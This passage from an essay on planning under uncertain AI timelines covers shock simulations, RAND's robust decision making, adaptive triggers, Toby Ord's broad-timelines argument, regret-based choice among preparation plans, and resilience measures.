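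| Counting shocks that come after the milestone | Over 20 years, a very long delay cuts 50% to 34% instead of 41% |
| Treating every delay as permanent | The result doesn't change when the delay goes from three years to thirty |
| Multiplying a high rate by the number of years | An 8% rate gives a "160% chance" over 20 years |
| Using a 20-year risk for a short timeline | Milestones due in 2028 and 2043 get the same discount |
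| Counting linked shocks separately | The separate risks add up to far more than the forecaster's own estimate for any disruption |
| Assuming that shocks only cause delays | No run ever beats its undisrupted date |
| Adding ordinary disruptions to a trend that includes them | The list contains events like TSMC's two-day stoppages |

Random noise can also hide the effect. With 10,000 runs, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, but the central shocks without war change the result by only about one point, so comparing two separate simulations would be unreliable. It is more reliable to use the same undisrupted dates with and without shocks and count how many runs the shocks move across the deadline. This cuts the standard error of the difference to about a tenth of a point.

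## Plan when the probabilities cannot be settled

The simulation's result depends most on how likely a war over Taiwan is and how long it would delay AI. Well-informed people can defend very different estimates of both, and more research may not resolve their disagreement before planners have to decide. Planners can instead look for a plan that would work tolerably well whichever forecast turned out to be right.

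### Testing plans instead of forecasts

In the early 1980s, analysts at RAND, an American research organization, argued over the value of computer models of combat. When a British fleet set out to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982, skeptics challenged the modelers to predict the war during the fleet's two-month voyage. The modelers refused, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The skeptics wondered how useful that insight could be if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

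RAND researchers later found a use for models that predict badly. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method called robust decision making, designed for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the model or the probabilities. Most analysts first predict the future and then look for the best response to it. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails:

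1. The people involved list their options, their goals and whatever they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each option through a model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different set of assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the combinations of assumptions that make each option fail.
4. They revise the options to fix those failures, compare the costs, and repeat the process until they have a plan that works in most of the futures.

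The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, tried this in 2007. It had planned to meet growing demand with 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to meet its targets. A case counted as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

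The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 cases. Most of these failures were caused by a combination of three conditions: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of that rain soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. Any one of these conditions alone did little harm.

The cheapest improvement was to let the plan change. The agency would take the same first steps, but compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This reduced the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose this version and added more recycling and storage of water from wet years, which reduced failures to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that the approach helped win support even from customers who doubted that the climate was changing, because nobody had to agree on a climate forecast.

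The cases cover a range of assumptions without regard to how likely each one is, so 25 failures out of 200 do not mean a 12.5% chance of failure.

The method can also show which disagreements matter. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a program that helped insurers pay for very large terrorist attacks. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that whether the program would save taxpayers money depended mostly on two of them, the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would decide to cover. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed Congress would cover none of these losses, and concluded the program would cost taxpayers money. Almost any other assumption about that share reversed their conclusion.

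Forecasts of how a shock would affect AI could easily depend on a similar assumption about what governments would do. A planner could run the simulation with war rates from 2% to 11% a year, delays from five months to four years, and several government responses, from rationing electricity to paying for new chip factories. The useful result would be a list of the combinations in which a particular plan fails.

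Robust decision making has been most popular in slower-moving fields, and RAND gives water, energy and coastal protection as examples. It also misses any kind of shock that the model leaves out, no matter how many runs analysts do. They can partly make up for this by including some runs in which AI progress stalls for a year or two for no stated reason.

### Setting triggers in advance

An adaptive plan states what to do now, what to monitor, and what to do if the monitored quantity passes a set level. One of the best-known protects London from flooding. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check conditions in the Thames estuary every five years, including sea level, population and the state of flood defenses, and update the plan every ten.

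The first full review changed several deadlines, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Defenses upstream of the Thames Barrier now need upgrading by 2050 instead of 2065. An upgraded or replacement barrier must be working by 2070, and officials now have to choose an option by 2040 instead of 2050 to leave time for planning and approval. Officials also found that planning new defenses downstream would take 10 to 15 years, not five.

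A trigger therefore has to come early enough for the response to be ready in time. Suppose a government wants new safety rules in force before AI reaches a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and needs nine months to write them. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double two and a half times while officials work. They have to start when it reaches

167 / 2^2.5 = 30 hours

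The longest horizon of any public model was already 27 hours in November 2026, so this government would have to start almost immediately. If a shock then lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, AI's horizon would take 18 months to grow from 30 hours to 167. The rules would be ready nine months early, which is a small drawback given that the government would not have had to predict the shock.

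Reviews also have to be much more frequent for AI than for a river. At the current pace, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, so a planner who checked it annually could miss the whole period between the trigger and the deadline.

Rare events make poor triggers for action when the response takes years. An invasion of Taiwan would clearly show the need for chip factories elsewhere, but TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production. Planners who want such factories to be useful in a war have to act on an earlier sign, such as a change in Chinese military activity, and accept some false alarms.

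### RAND's advice on AGI forecasts

In their early 2026 review of AGI forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Gopal Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments to treat the forecasts as scenarios and not to build policy around a single date. Military planners already do this when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11, 2001, even if they think it unlikely, because the consequences would be so serious. Taiwan is an analogy here, since the review is about preparing for AGI and not about shocks that might delay it, but the advice applies equally well to a war that cuts off the supply of chips.

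Sarma and colleagues also consider the argument that governments should assume AGI will come soon, because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too early. They find it partly persuasive, but note that it could justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed rules could also protect large companies from smaller competitors or hold back defensive uses of AI, and these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions the rules prevented. They propose starting with measures that are useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems.

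Other measures can wait for different kinds of evidence. Security rules should be based on what AI can do in tests, before companies release it. Help for displaced workers can start once they lose their jobs, but governments need to set up the programs beforehand, which can take years.

The review suggests reconsidering long timelines if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects without human help or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

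AI has met the software trigger only if the trigger is interpreted loosely. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, roughly three times the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured, and that horizon requires success only half the time. On the current trend, AI would reach 80 hours around May 2027. However, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) found that AI can already rebuild entire programs without seeing their source code. Rebuilding a large program this way could take a person weeks. Such work suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the copy against the original.

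Everyday work is messier than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Anyone waiting for AI to handle ordinary multiweek projects reliably could therefore have to wait until well after May 2027.

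Whether AI has met the research trigger depends on what counts as research. Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimates to mean that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The work then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so a speed-up of 1.7 implies that AI does 41% of it. But a shortage of compute also holds progress back. If researchers have to work ten times as fast for progress to double, as Cotra estimated, then by the same formula AI would have to do 90% of the work to double progress.

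AI therefore probably does more than half of the labor at Anthropic, but this does not show that it can choose what to work on. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress at one company also does not establish that AI has automated half of the research across the industry.

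Sarma and colleagues warn against using such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically, because people can't specify the right threshold in advance and will argue about what it means once AI crosses it. AI passed professional exams and many supposedly difficult benchmarks without a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues' own list of what AI could do also soon went out of date. It placed the best models well below experts on the mathematics test FrontierMath, but models reached 94% by September.

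Officials can ignore a flexible trigger, so a reasonable compromise is to make the review automatic but leave the decision open. The plan would name the measurement, the organization that takes it, and the officials who must meet within, say, 30 days of AI crossing the threshold.

### Toby Ord's case for planning with broad timelines

In a Forethought essay, Ord forecasts transformative AI with a median date of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He warns against two ways of misusing such a wide range. One is to pick the most convenient date, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which will probably not happen until it is too late for all but the crudest responses.

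He recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. But some people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival, neglecting work that would be useful only if AI took longer.

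Ord uses the example of writing a book to show how much expected value that bet loses. A book takes about five years from planning to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so a book that would be worthless afterwards keeps 80% of its expected value. To match a project with immediate results, it only has to be 1.25 times as valuable before that discount. The same reasoning applies to doing a PhD or founding a research field. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it would remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, partly because work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later.

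But for someone who puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 70%, the book keeps only 30% of its value and has to be more than three times as good as the alternative. Ord's argument for some long projects is therefore strongest for a large community with varied skills, and weaker as advice to an individual who has good reason to expect transformative AI soon.

If AI arrives late, the world would also have changed by then. Ord points out that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan, or a financial bubble may have burst and caused today's leading AI companies to fail. A plan for late arrival should not depend on the present companies or governments still being in charge, especially if a major shock delayed AI.

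### Choosing by regret

Suppose an organization has to divide its effort between preparing for early AI and preparing for AI delayed by a shock. It scores each plan from 0 to 10 in each future. A plan's regret in a given future is the difference between its score and the best score available in that future.

| Plan | Score if AI comes early | Score if a shock delays AI | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
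| Prepare only for early arrival | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Prepare only for late arrival | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Split the effort | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Splitting has the smallest worst-case regret, and finding this out requires no probabilities. If p is the chance that AI comes early, the expected scores are

Early only: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

Late only: p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 9p

Split: 7

Splitting has the best expected score when p is between 33% and 62.5%. Preparing only for late arrival is best below that range, and preparing only for early arrival is best above it.

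Without shocks, AI in the earlier simulation had a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline. Different assumptions about shocks lowered that chance to between 40% and almost 50%. If arriving by the deadline counts as early, splitting is the better choice for every one of those results, so this organization could stop debating how often solar storms, or even wars, occur. If the chance without shocks had been 65%, a loss of a few points could change the organization's choice, and it would have reason to continue the debate.

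The regret rule can also lead to a bad choice. If splitting scored only 5 in each future, its largest regret would be 5, still the smallest of the three plans. Yet for every value of p, one of the other two plans would have a higher expected score. Splitting has to score at least 5.8 in both futures to be the best choice at even one value of p. Half-measures often work badly, so a planner should check that the split plan would really score 7 in both futures.

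An option that nobody chooses can also change which plan the rule selects. Adding a reckless plan that scores 16 if AI comes early and 0 if it is delayed raises the largest regret from splitting to 9, but leaves the largest regret from preparing only for early arrival at 8. The rule now selects preparing only for early arrival, although neither of the original plans has changed.

### Whether a choice implies a probability

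Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, object that planners can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Leonard Savage, the statistician who proposed the regret rule in 1951, proved three years later that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as though maximizing an expected score, using some set of probabilities. By this reasoning, an organization that splits its effort is acting as if the chance of early arrival were between 33% and 62.5%, so it might as well state that range and let others criticize it.

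The reply is that the organization needs only the range. One member might put the chance at 35% and another at 60%, and both can vote for splitting without settling their dispute. Lempert and colleagues turn the Bayesian point into a practical question by asking what we would have to believe to choose option B over option A. Here, a supporter of preparing only for early arrival has to argue that p is above 62.5%, which is a much narrower question than the whole forecast.

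The reply fails if the members' estimates run from 50% to 80%, because splitting is better by one point at 50% and preparing only for early arrival is better by 1.4 points at 80%. The organization then has to decide how much weight to give each end of the range, so it does need a judgment about probabilities, as the Bayesians say.

### Building resilience

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb advises people to "invest in preparedness, not in prediction". As an investor, he kept 85–90% of his money in extremely safe assets and put the rest into very speculative bets, which protected him from ruin while leaving him a chance of very large gains. An AI company could similarly hold enough cash to survive a financial crisis, spread its data centers over several power grids and keep copies of its models in different places. These precautions would help in many kinds of shock, including some that nobody has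 listed.

Whether resilience is worthwhile depends on how much must be given up for it. Suppose the organization in the example prepares only for early arrival but also builds a reserve, which lowers the score by one point in either future and adds five points if a shock comes. The plan then scores 9 and 6. Its expected score is higher than that of any of the three original plans when p is between 33% and 80%, so the reserve makes the choice less sensitive to the forecast. If the reserve lowered the score by four points instead, the plan would score 6 and 3, which is worse in both futures than splitting.

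Nobody can prepare for everything, so following Taleb's advice still requires rough estimates. Spare transformers would shorten a blackout after a solar storm but would not help in a blockade of Taiwan, and a government that can afford only one precaution has to decide which danger is greater. Very imprecise estimates can be enough. In the central estimates, war over Taiwan contributes more than 300 times as much average delay as solar storms, so even a tenfold error in either figure would not change which matters more for AI timelines.

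Planners also have to decide what they want to protect. More chip factories outside Taiwan would shorten the delay in AI progress after an invasion, which would help AI companies and their customers. But a safety agency that was behind schedule might have used the longer delay to catch up, so it would need plans that depend less on extra time.
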